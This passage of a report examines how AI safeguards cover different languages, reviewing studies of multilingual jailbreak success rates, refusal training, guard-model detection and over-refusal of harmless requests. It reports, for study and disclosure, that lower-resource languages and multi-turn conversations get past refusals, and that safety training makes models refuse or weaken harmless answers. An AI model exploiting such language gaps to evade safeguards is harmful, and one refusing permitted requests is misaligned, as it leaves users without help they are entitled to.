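# Disclosing which languages an AI model's safeguards cover

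## What it means for a safeguard to cover a language

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. The organisation that trains and releases the model is its developer, and a company that puts it into a product for its own users is a deployer. Developers offer these models in dozens or hundreds of languages and add safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harmful output or use. Examples include refusals that the model learns in training, filters that check input and output text, and an on-screen helpline number.

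Developers often build and test a model's safeguards mainly in English. Whether a safeguard also works in Polish or Hausa has to be tested, and in their systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) warn that safety mechanisms may not carry over well. A deployer about to launch in either language would want to know whether they do. Developers can disclose language coverage by publishing which safeguards work in which languages, but they first have to define what it means for a safeguard to work in a language, which is harder than it looks.

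### One request, several layers

Suppose a clinic in Nairobi runs a health chatbot on a foundation model, and a patient writes to it in Swahili that she wants to hurt herself.

Her message may first reach an input filter, usually a guard model, which is a separate classifier that checks text and blocks or flags harmful content. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, one such model, Llama Guard 4, receives the user's message with a list of fourteen harm categories, including self-harm, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" and the categories that apply.

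The foundation model then writes a reply. The developer has trained it to decline harmful requests or answer them safely, and this refusal training should produce a sympathetic reply that directs the patient to help. An output filter checks the reply before the patient reads it. Llama Guard can also do this job, but it needs the patient's message for context as well as the reply. An output filter therefore has to handle two texts, possibly in two languages.

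Product features that would look much alike to a person in distress can work differently. On Claude.ai, a banner with helplines comes from a detection system separate from the model, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's referral to a helpline as "built into model behavior". Testing Anthropic's detection system in Swahili would therefore not settle whether Claude itself responds well in Swahili, whereas for ChatGPT the model's own Swahili responses are what need testing.

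The developer and the deployer each control some of the layers. The developer does the refusal training, although a deployer can add its own instructions and, if the developer has released the model's weights for download, retrain the model. Both share responsibility for filters. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails in two tiers, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists English, French and Spanish as the languages of the Classic tier. If the clinic picks Classic, it has no filter for Swahili, however careful the model's developer was.

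Anyone who deploys an open-weight model also has to supply the filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that companies may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people would build the systems. In the model description on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, Meta similarly advises developers to deploy tools like Llama Guard along with the model. Other safeguards are features of a particular product. The automated detection in Anthropic's self-harm protocol runs in the company's "consumer facing application", so a clinic that uses the same model through an API should not assume that its patients would see the banner.

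In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, proposes that developers publish their test methods, results, limitations and gaps, and write documentation for the companies that use their models. Those companies then assess the risks of their particular use. A clinic may know that its patients write in Swahili, for example, but it needs the developer to tell it whether the safeguards were tested in that language.

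### A definition

A safeguard covers a language when it operates on text in that language and has met a stated standard in tests in that language. The language is then a safeguarded language for that particular safeguard. This is a stronger claim than calling it an evaluated language, which means that somebody has tested the safeguard in it, whatever the result. It is a much stronger claim than calling it a supported language, which means that the developer says the model can be used in it. Developers' documents do not always distinguish these claims.

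AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows what coverage looks like pair by pair. AWS uses "supported" in its own sense: the company has tested the filter in the language but not tuned it. "Optimized and supported" means both. Here are five of the safeguards and a handful of languages, with the larger Standard tier wherever the language list depends on the tier:

| Safeguard | English | Hindi | Hindi in Latin script | Swahili | Hausa |
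|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters and prompt attacks | tuned and tested | tuned and tested | not listed | tested | not listed |
| Denied topics (subjects the deployer bans) | tuned and tested | tuned and tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Word filters | tested | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Sensitive information filters | tuned and tested | tuned and tested | not listed | not listed | not listed |
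| Contextual grounding checks | tuned and tested | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |

A deployer working in Hausa can use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to ban a topic but cannot rely on its general harm filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced "support for up to 60 languages" without showing this difference. Even the detailed list gives no scores and no pass mark, so strictly speaking it identifies which languages were evaluated but does not show which ones meet the definition of coverage.

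A stated standard also has to name the harm. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, discuss an international testing exercise with a substantial Swahili component that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It did not address hate speech or self-harm, so it does not show that Swahili safety as a whole "has been evaluated". The form of the test matters as well, because a model can pass single-message tests and still fail when an attempt is spread over a conversation. The same paper recounts that an early study got unsafe answers to about 83% of its Swahili jailbreak attempts (requests designed to defeat refusals) on a 2023-era model. A 2026 replication found that developers had largely closed off single-message attempts of this kind, but attempts spread over a conversation in lower-resource languages still drew harmful responses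 at rates from roughly 42% to 71%.

### Four states of coverage

For any safeguard and language, there are four situations worth telling apart, because a deployer should do something different in each.

A safeguard may not exist in a given language. Claude's crisis resources include a digital safety plan, which is a short guide that a person writes for their own bad moments. Anthropic lists nine languages for the plan, and Swahili is not among them, so a deployer who needs such a tool in Swahili has to find another.

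A safeguard may be present in a language but weaker than it is in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind those in English, with the weakest results on jailbreaks and the strongest on intellectual property. Human judgment overrode the automated grader wherever they disagreed, which makes the finding more credible than a purely automated score, though the report calls its findings indicative. A deployer who knows about a weakness can add a second filter or narrow what the product does.

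It may be present but untested. Microsoft says that it has trained and tested its Content Safety filter in eight languages and that the filter can work in others, though "the quality might vary". Here the deployer's job is to run a test. (AWS, by contrast, calls its guardrails "ineffective" in languages off its list. The same blank cell in a table can therefore mean "absent" at one company and "untested" at another, and a good disclosure would fill the cell in.)

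Finally, the safeguard may differ on purpose because local laws or services differ. OpenAI has ChatGPT refer people in the United States to the 988 crisis line, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an international directory. Identical behaviour everywhere would be worse, since an American number is of little use to someone in Britain. The deployer should check that the local version is correct and, if it is, keep the difference.

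### Gaps that are not language gaps

A safeguard has a language gap when it works better in some languages than in others, and English can be one of the weaker ones. People confuse three other problems with this gap.

A model has a capability gap in a language when it reads or writes that language badly. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a general knowledge exam professionally translated into fourteen languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 85.9% in Spanish, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. These scores measure knowledge and comprehension and don't directly measure refusals. A capability gap can hurt people even when every safeguard works as designed. Digital Trends, summarising a report by the news site Rest of World, describes a machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Neither a filter for violence or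 hate nor better refusal training would prevent that error.

A cultural gap arises when a harm has no English counterpart, such as a slur based on local history. Even a well-translated English test set will not include such harms. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that detecting unsafe content in Taiwanese Mandarin requires cultural knowledge acquired in pre-training, when a model learns from bulk text, and that later training on translated safety data is not enough. If this is right, a filter could score as well on prompts translated into Taiwanese Mandarin as on the English originals and still miss local abuse. "Chinese" would also be too broad an entry in a list of covered languages. AWS already separates Chinese by script. Its content filters are tuned for Simplified Chinese but only tested for Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

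Safeguards can also vary by country. Anthropic draws its helplines from a network in more than 170 countries, and the user's location determines which ones appear, so a German speaker in Texas gets American resources. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but lawful speech in the United States, so a product that blocked it for users in Germany would be doing so because of their location rather than their language. AWS lists no regions in Africa or South America for the Standard tier, although the tier's filters handle Swahili and Portuguese, so a deployer in Nairobi or São Paulo would have to set up its guardrail on another continent.

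### Four hard cases

A filter that runs on all text but was trained mostly on English operates in Swahili, because it returns a verdict on Swahili text. That satisfies half the definition. Unless someone has tested it in Swahili against a standard, its state is "present but untested". A filter can be trained on far more languages than it is designed to support. In a post for developers, Microsoft says that its filter's model was trained on more than 100 languages and that its design supports eight. Training data in a language does not amount to coverage, and a filter can cover a language without it, as when an English-trained filter passes a proper Swahili test.

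For a crisis message to help a user, the detector has to recognise distress in her language, the message has to be in a language she reads, and the helpline has to exist where she is. The first two conditions depend on language and the third depends on country, and each can fail alone. An English speaker in Ireland gets nothing from a banner that appears only in the United States, even if the detector works perfectly in English. Anthropic's help page gives the languages of the safety plan and the basis for selecting helplines, but it does not list the languages covered by the detection system that triggers the banner.

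A safety score is most misleading when a model looks safe because its answers are incoherent. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that in lower-resource languages (those with little digital text or labelled data) models gave harmful answers more often and also gave less relevant ones. The first effect lowers a safety score, while the second can raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests in English and in another language. In English the model refuses 95 and answers 5 harmfully. In the other language it refuses 45, gives 50 garbled replies and answers 5 harmfully. The unsafe response rate, the share of test prompts that receive a harmful answer, is 5% in both. Among the replies that make sense, however, it is 5% in English and 10% in the other language. Even the 10% may understate how often the model tries to comply, because a refusal is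 short and formulaic and so probably easier to write correctly than a long harmful answer. If so, attempts to comply are over-represented among the garbled replies.

A model may appear safe in a language only because its replies are garbled, and this apparent protection would disappear as soon as the developer released a model that wrote the language better. The definition excludes this case if the standard requires intelligible answers, so a tester has to count garbled replies separately and also check that the model can answer harmless requests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the same complaint about existing benchmarks, where basic grammatical failure confounds the safety result.

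The last case is a user who mixes two languages in one message, as many people in Nairobi do with Swahili and English. Microsoft says that its filter can handle several languages in the same text. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites an earlier synthesis which concluded that guardrails weaken sharply on mixed input, as they do on lower-resource languages. Covering Swahili and English separately therefore does not guarantee coverage of the mixture, which needs its own test. Testing every combination is impractical, since 60 languages make 1,770 pairs, but a developer can test the few mixtures that its product's users actually write.

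### Resource level, and why "non-English" is too coarse

Researchers often sort languages by resource level, roughly the amount of data available for building and testing language technology. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, measuring unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by entries in two large catalogues. The bottom class has virtually no data and holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers. The top class holds seven languages, including English, Spanish, Japanese and French. Swahili is in the third class from the bottom, where languages have a small set of labelled datasets. Labelled data matters for safeguards because filters learn from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and testers need such examples too.

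The classes are useful for orientation, but researchers disagree on their boundaries. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers on such languages and found no shared definition. Some papers defined the term by a lack of data, others by money and politics, the number of speakers or experts, missing software, or the community's say in what gets built. Two languages in one class can also differ a great deal. Cherokee has better digital support than Greenlandic, even though Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Greenlandic has about 50,000 and official status. Studies also classify Swahili differently. Onuoha and colleagues point out that two of the studies they audited call it low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while others treat it as mid-resource because more curated datasets exist for it.

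More important for disclosure, a language's resource level only partly predicts its coverage. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, examining each language slice (the part of a dataset that concerns one language) separately. Some problems followed resource level. In one pipeline that processed Hausa and Swahili the same way, a Hausa slice fell below the threshold for translation quality, while Swahili cleared it comfortably. But they found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. Swahili's higher resource ranking therefore doesn't help the Nairobi clinic with the category its patient's message falls into.

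"Non-English" is an even cruder category because it groups French with Hausa. An average across such a group can hide the languages that matter most. In OpenAI's fourteen-language exam, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% and scored between 80.9% and 85.9% in twelve of the languages, but its Yoruba score was almost 19 points below the average. The exam measured capability, but averaging unsafe response rates could hide a language in the same way. Replacing "non-English" with "low-resource" does not fix this. The 2026 review of safety alignment in lower-resource languages criticizes earlier surveys for grouping African languages into a generic low-resource category, and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* cites a survey of nearly 300 publications in which even well-resourced languages other than English got minimal attention from safety researchers. A disclosure has to name each language, and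 for languages like Hindi or Chinese, the script or variety as well.

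## Why a model's own refusals vary by language

A foundation model uses the same weights for every language, so training it to refuse harmful requests in English also changes its behaviour in Swahili, sometimes nearly as much as in English and sometimes hardly at all. Most explanations researchers offer for this variation begin with the text the model learned from before it was trained to refuse.

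### From bulk text to refusals

English usually dominates a model's pre-training text. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that English made up 92.65% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinese made up 0.13% of the text for Meta's Llama 2. After pre-training, a model can provide a good deal of information about harmful subjects and rarely refuses to do so.

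The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. Often the developer also collects preference data, pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then adjusts the foundation model towards answers that score well. Most of the examples and pairs are in English.

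A user may ask in Swahili for something the model refuses in English. If pre-training has taught the model that the two requests mean much the same, they should produce similar internal states, and the refusal learned in English should also apply in Swahili. If the model has seen little Swahili, the request may produce an internal state that refusal training did not cover, yet the model may still understand enough to give a harmful answer.

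One remedy is to translate the training data, but the reward model may be weak in the same languages because it usually starts as a pre-trained language model. Poor translation can also spoil the examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 translated examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

The way text is split up for a model may also affect its refusals. Software called a tokeniser cuts text into short pieces, or tokens, and it tends to break words from under-represented languages into more of them. In a review of lower-resource languages, Lucas and colleagues report that people writing in non-Latin scripts can pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange. They also link this fragmentation to weaker representations of meaning and less reliable refusals, though they doubt it is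 the main cause. In their view, it makes a model's answers less coherent but doesn't explain why reward models fail during training.

### The gap opens when refusal training begins

*The Language Barrier* reports the best-known experiment on where the gap comes from. The researchers first sent GPT-4 machine-translated harmful requests. In each of nine high-resource languages, 0% to 2% of the relevant answers were harmful, compared with 25% to 38% in each of nine lower-resource languages. They then used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 because Meta had released versions from before and after refusal training.

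Before refusal training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in high-resource languages (77.4%) and lower-resource ones (80.4%). In the version Meta trained, the rates fell to about 36% and 57%. Refusal training therefore made the model safer in both groups of languages but widened the gap between them from 3 points to about 21.

Meta had not said which languages its safety data covered, so *The Language Barrier* repeated the training with a public dataset translated into five high-resource and five lower-resource languages, and the gap appeared again. After supervised fine-tuning, 57.4% of responses were harmful in the high-resource group and 70.6% in the lower-resource group. After RLHF, the rates were 66.0% and 78.0%. Because each language had an equal share of the data, the researchers ruled out an uneven mix in refusal training as the cause and pointed to pre-training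 instead.

Their direct test of that explanation is less convincing. They applied the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in each group, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. The paper counts the drop as support, but the experiment doesn't show that extra pre-training closes the gap. Pre-training remains a plausible cause, and more multilingual text of a different kind might narrow the gap.

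### Where the 49–50% figure comes from

Drawing on a review of 207 studies, Lucas and colleagues put reward-model accuracy at 49–50% in lower-resource languages. Accuracy is how often the reward model picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. If a reward model can't distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer, it gives RLHF no useful training signal. The review concludes that refusal training after pre-training is "structurally ineffective" for these languages.

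*The Language Barrier* reports that a multilingual reward model was 63.3% accurate in high-resource languages and 49.4% accurate in lower-resource ones. Adding a technique meant to strengthen the model changed those results to 65.9% and 49.9%. Even the high-resource accuracy is unimpressive. The results come from a single small table and one Llama 2-era setup, which relied on machine translation into languages such as Igbo and Kamba. If the translation blurred the difference between good and bad answers, even an excellent reward model would have scored poorly.

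Lucas and colleagues also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which reports much better results. The ten best reward models averaged between 68.1% and 83.5% across 23 languages, and their lowest score in any single language was 57.5%, in Persian. On safety questions, they scored about six points lower on average in other languages than in English. The benchmark has no results for Hausa, Igbo or Kamba, so it doesn't refute the older figure of 49–50%, but it does show that the figure doesn't describe non-English languages in general.

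Reward models have also improved. *mR3* (Wijaya and Winata, 2025) describes reward models trained on 72 languages that beat a model up to nine times their size on multilingual tests, and *CroCo* (2026) found that two newer models outperformed the M-RewardBench baselines. Ranking answers correctly within a language may not be enough, though, because a reward model can do that and still score some languages systematically higher than others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examined this problem in 23 languages.

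Lucas and colleagues say that the 49–50% figure needs independent replication, but they also write that it holds "regardless of model scale", which the original experiment cannot show. Developers don't need to rely on the figure, because anyone who trains with a reward model can measure its accuracy in Hausa or Swahili on pairs that fluent speakers have checked.

### Does a Hausa request reach the English refusal?

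Other researchers study a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it reads a prompt. They can average the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. They call the difference the English refusal direction. If harmful prompts in another language shift the hidden state in the same direction, the model may refuse them too.

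Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, applied this idea to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in an August 2026 study. They translated an English set of harmful requests, had native speakers correct the translations, and wrote a second version of each request in locally natural terms. They then measured how much of the English direction survived in each language:

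$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{L}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100$$

Here $r_L$ is the harmful-minus-harmless difference in language $L$, and the dot measures how far two such differences point the same way. A score of 100% would mean that the whole English signal is present. Zero means that none of it is, and a negative score means that harmful requests shift the hidden state in the opposite direction. These are the results for the corrected translations at layer 16 of three open models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

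| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

All but one of the scores are under 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%, but in Mistral Swahili had the lowest score of the four languages. Transfer to Swahili therefore depends on the model, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another. The locally phrased requests gave similar scores. In these models, most of the drop in transfer occurs between English and the African language, and only a little between literal and local wording.

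The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Oppong and colleagues measured hidden states and did not use the models' answers, so the scores don't show how often any model would have complied. The scores are also correlations, so a model might refuse in Hausa through some other internal mechanism, or fail to refuse for a reason unrelated to this direction. To establish cause, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the signal while the model processed Hausa and see whether its refusals changed.

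Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) came close to running such a test for European languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, they studied versions of Llama in which other people had already disabled the refusal direction. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the unsafe response rate rose in all twelve languages they tested, from 3% to 81% in English and from 7% to 73% in Slovenian. Refusals in those languages evidently depend on a shared mechanism. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* summarises another study that found a common refusal direction across languages in which models had learned to refuse. These findings are compatible with the African results if refusals in a language come to depend on the shared mechanism only after the model has learned that language well enough.

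In 2023, Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the user's language, and unsafe answers to non-English requests fell by 42%. This also suggests that the model could refuse these requests in English, but that asking in another language did not always trigger the refusal.

### English is not always the safest language

Wang and colleagues tried that instruction in their work on XSafety, a test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. They ran the test on ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, Llama 2 Chat and the open model Vicuna. All four were less safe outside English. Averaged over the models, the unsafe response rate was 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages. ChatGPT's rate was 1.0% in English and 15.9% across the other languages, including 37.4% in Bengali.

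Even then, the pattern did not closely follow resource level. The unsafe rate was 29.9% for Japanese and 13.7% for Spanish, although both languages are in the top class of the ranking by Joshi and colleagues. Those four models are now of historical interest, but some people still believe that models are always safest in English. A much larger study gives a reason to drop that belief.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million responses. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the older work would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in lower-resource languages. Grok's unsafe response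 rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

A configuration is a model at a particular sampling setting, which controls how much randomness goes into its answers, and the 61 configurations come from only 16 underlying models. The 22 that showed the reversal were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two from Claude, so the finding is mostly about two developers' models. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was around 3%, so its reversal involves small differences. Grok is still not a safe choice in Bengali, where it failed about twice as often as the worst GPT configuration did across all ten languages.

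Misunderstanding alone doesn't explain why Grok looked safer in other languages. The researchers found that Grok failed to understand the request in just 2.2% of its responses, and after they corrected for this, English remained 6 to 9 points worse than every lower-resource language. The prompts may also work best in English, because people originally wrote them in English. The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety, whose prompts come mainly from a Chinese dataset, and again found 22 reversals, this time among 53 configurations. However, eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group that showed reversals, and eight GPT ones had joined it. The reversal therefore isn't limited to one set of prompts, although the prompts apparently affect which models show it. Nobody has yet explained why it happens.

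### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe response rate mixes together several possible reasons for failure. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from exam scoring called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time, from a record of who answered what correctly. Here the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The researchers estimate four main quantities:

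- Model robustness, $\theta_j$, is how reliably model $j$ gives safe answers.
- Prompt hardness, $\beta_i$, is how difficult prompt $i$ is to handle safely in English.
- Language difficulty, $\gamma_L$, is how much harder language $L$ makes prompts in general.
- The prompt-specific gap, $\tau_{iL}$, is how much harder prompt $i$ is in language $L$ than its English hardness and the general difficulty of the language would predict.

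The probability of a safe answer is then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. The term $\delta_{jL}$ raises or lowers one model's robustness in one language, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero.

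Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has robustness 2, a prompt has hardness 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1. In English the chance of a safe answer is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. In a language with difficulty 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If the prompt also has a gap of 1.2 in that language, it falls to 50%. But if the prompt has no gap and the model is 0.5 more robust in that language, the chance is 85%, higher than in English, even though the language is harder for models in general. A reversal like Grok's can arise this way.

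The data alone can't determine how much of a failure comes from the language and how much from the prompt, because raising a language's general difficulty and lowering all its prompt-specific gaps by the same amount leaves the predicted answers unchanged. To separate the two, the researchers picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps are small unless the data show otherwise. Both choices are reasonable, but the estimates depend on them.

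A model could have a respectable overall refusal rate in Swahili and still fail to refuse particular requests that it refuses in English. In Javanese, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder than in English after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination.

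Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, although some extreme gaps did come from translation errors, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. That sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

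### Does training in more languages close the gap?

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani ran the most direct experiment on this. They took two Llama models with their refusals disabled and retrained them on pairs of answers, one a refusal and the other harmful. They used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, so a weak reward model could not distort the result. One training set was English only, and another had equal amounts of twelve European languages. Their lower-resource group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more digital text than Kamba or Twi.

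Before retraining, the 70-billion-parameter model had an average unsafe response rate of 68.7% in the lower-resource group. English-only training reduced this to 9.1%, so much of its effect carried over to those languages. Balanced training reduced it to 0.8%. The difference was especially large in Slovenian, where the rate was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after balanced training.

The balanced set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. A third training set was six times as large as the English one but covered only the six high-resource languages. After training on it, the lower-resource average was 5.2%. More data evidently helped, but including the lower-resource languages probably helped too.

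The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gave the opposite result. In the lower-resource group, its average unsafe rate was 3.3% after English-only training and 6.0% after balanced training. Multilingual training therefore doesn't always work better than English-only training, and a developer has to check each model. Both models had already learned to refuse before this retraining, which may have partly revived that earlier behaviour. Training a model that had never refused might transfer less well across languages.

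Other methods aim to avoid collecting refusals in every language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes one that pushes a model to represent the same request similarly across languages. The paper also reports that jailbreaks succeeded up to 16.6 points more often after researchers trained multilingual models on refusals copied from an OpenAI model, because some of those refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous examples reduced the damage.

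A developer can also reduce unsafe answers by making a model refuse too much. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani checked general knowledge and fluency, and report that multilingual training can improve safety without lowering general performance. But their evaluation doesn't include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and the preferred answer in their training data is always a refusal. A low rate of unsafe responses doesn't show that a model would still answer a patient who needs to know the safe dose of a painkiller.

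Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this other side. They took four open models and compared each with a version of itself that had its refusals disabled. Both versions answered harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An LLM judge, a language model used for grading, then chose the more helpful answer. The safety cost in a language is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins, and the extra cost of using that language is

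$$\text{extra cost}_L = \text{cost}_L - \text{cost}_{\text{English}}$$

Comparing two versions of one model matters, because a model that writes poor Thai will write it in both versions.

In most of the non-English cases, users got less protection and a larger loss of helpfulness than in English. In Chinese, the models gained nearly as much safety as in English, but most of them still lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages only because its refusals were not working there.

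Outright refusals accounted for most of the loss on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, refusals accounted for little of the loss, which came mainly from less practical or less complete answers. A developer who counts only wrongful refusals would miss that part of the loss. The comparisons depend on machine translation and an automated grader, so native speakers should confirm the size of the effect.

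Researchers don't yet know whether multilingual refusal training makes models refuse harmless requests more or less often. To find out, they would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on English data and one on data balanced across languages, and send both harmless requests in every language. The closest evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who studied Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, two models whose developers stress broad language support. Both gained safety fairly evenly across languages but lost more helpfulness outside English. Equalizing the rate of unsafe answers across languages therefore may not equalize helpfulness.

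### What an English result can tell a developer

English results are useful for deciding what to test. When Zhang and colleagues hid one language from their statistical model and predicted its results from the others, the model ranked a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one about 87.5% of the time. Prompts that are hard in several languages are likely to be hard in another. But this prediction used data from nine languages, so English alone would be a weaker guide, and even a good ranking doesn't give the actual failure rate.

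That rate can be far from the English one. On the test by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the standard Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of English requests, 2.3% of Polish ones and 34.6% of Latvian ones. A deployer in Latvia could not have predicted this from the English figure. The rate can also be lower than in English, as it is for Grok, so a developer can't add a safety margin to the English figure and publish it for every other language.

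Results in a closely related language are not a reliable substitute either. Some related pairs, such as Portuguese and Spanish, had similar unsafe rates. But after English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model had an unsafe rate of 3.2% in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak, even though speakers of the two languages largely understand each other.

A single answer is also weaker evidence of how a model behaves in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent in lower-resource languages, where the same prompt more often drew a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. A developer who tests each Swahili prompt only once may record a refusal and miss the harmful answer that a second attempt would have drawn.

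A good test result in Swahili can stop being valid once the model is retrained. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that training a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new data are harmless. If the clinic in Nairobi retrains an open model on its own Swahili health leaflets, it will need to test the refusals again, whatever the developer found before release.

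## Filters and product features that work in only some languages

A deployer that doubts its model will reliably refuse harmful requests in Swahili can add a filter. But the usual filter is a guard model, a language model trained on its own text and labelled examples, so it may be weak in languages that the deployer's main model handles well.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) introduces a guard model for Southeast Asian languages. Like Llama Guard, the model receives the user's message and a list of harm categories in a template that asks for "safe" or "unsafe". It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the answer, and the most probable token is the verdict.

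A guard model has to process the language and also distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, which it learns to do mainly from labelled examples. Shan and Yang started from SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter chat model made for Southeast Asian languages. With only the template, it caught 15% of harmful prompts across ten languages. After training on about 14,800 labelled prompts, it caught 97%. A model can evidently process a language and still miss most harmful prompts in it. A chatbot may likewise be able to process a Burmese request that a smaller guard model, trained mostly on English examples, fails to block.

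The test set began as English prompts, which the researchers put through Google Translate into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They compared three existing guard models on it:

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught in English | Harmful prompts caught in the nine other languages | Share of all flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 59% | 50% | 96% |
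| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 45% | 36% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60% | 29% | 91% |

The small Llama Guard's detection rate was equal across languages because it was hardly detecting anything. Harmful prompts made up about 36% of the full test set, so a filter that flagged messages at random would also have been right about 36% of the time. A developer who publishes detection rates by language should publish false alarms beside them.

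The 97% for SEALGuard should be discounted somewhat because its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. It had learned how harm was labeled in that collection, and the other guards had not. Llama Guard caught only 59% of the prompts even in English, although Shan and Yang cite 95% accuracy for it on other English data. Comparing a single guard's results across languages is more trustworthy because the labels are the same in each language, though bad translations could account for part of the drop.

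How much a drop like this matters depends on the model behind the filter. If the two layers fail independently, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is

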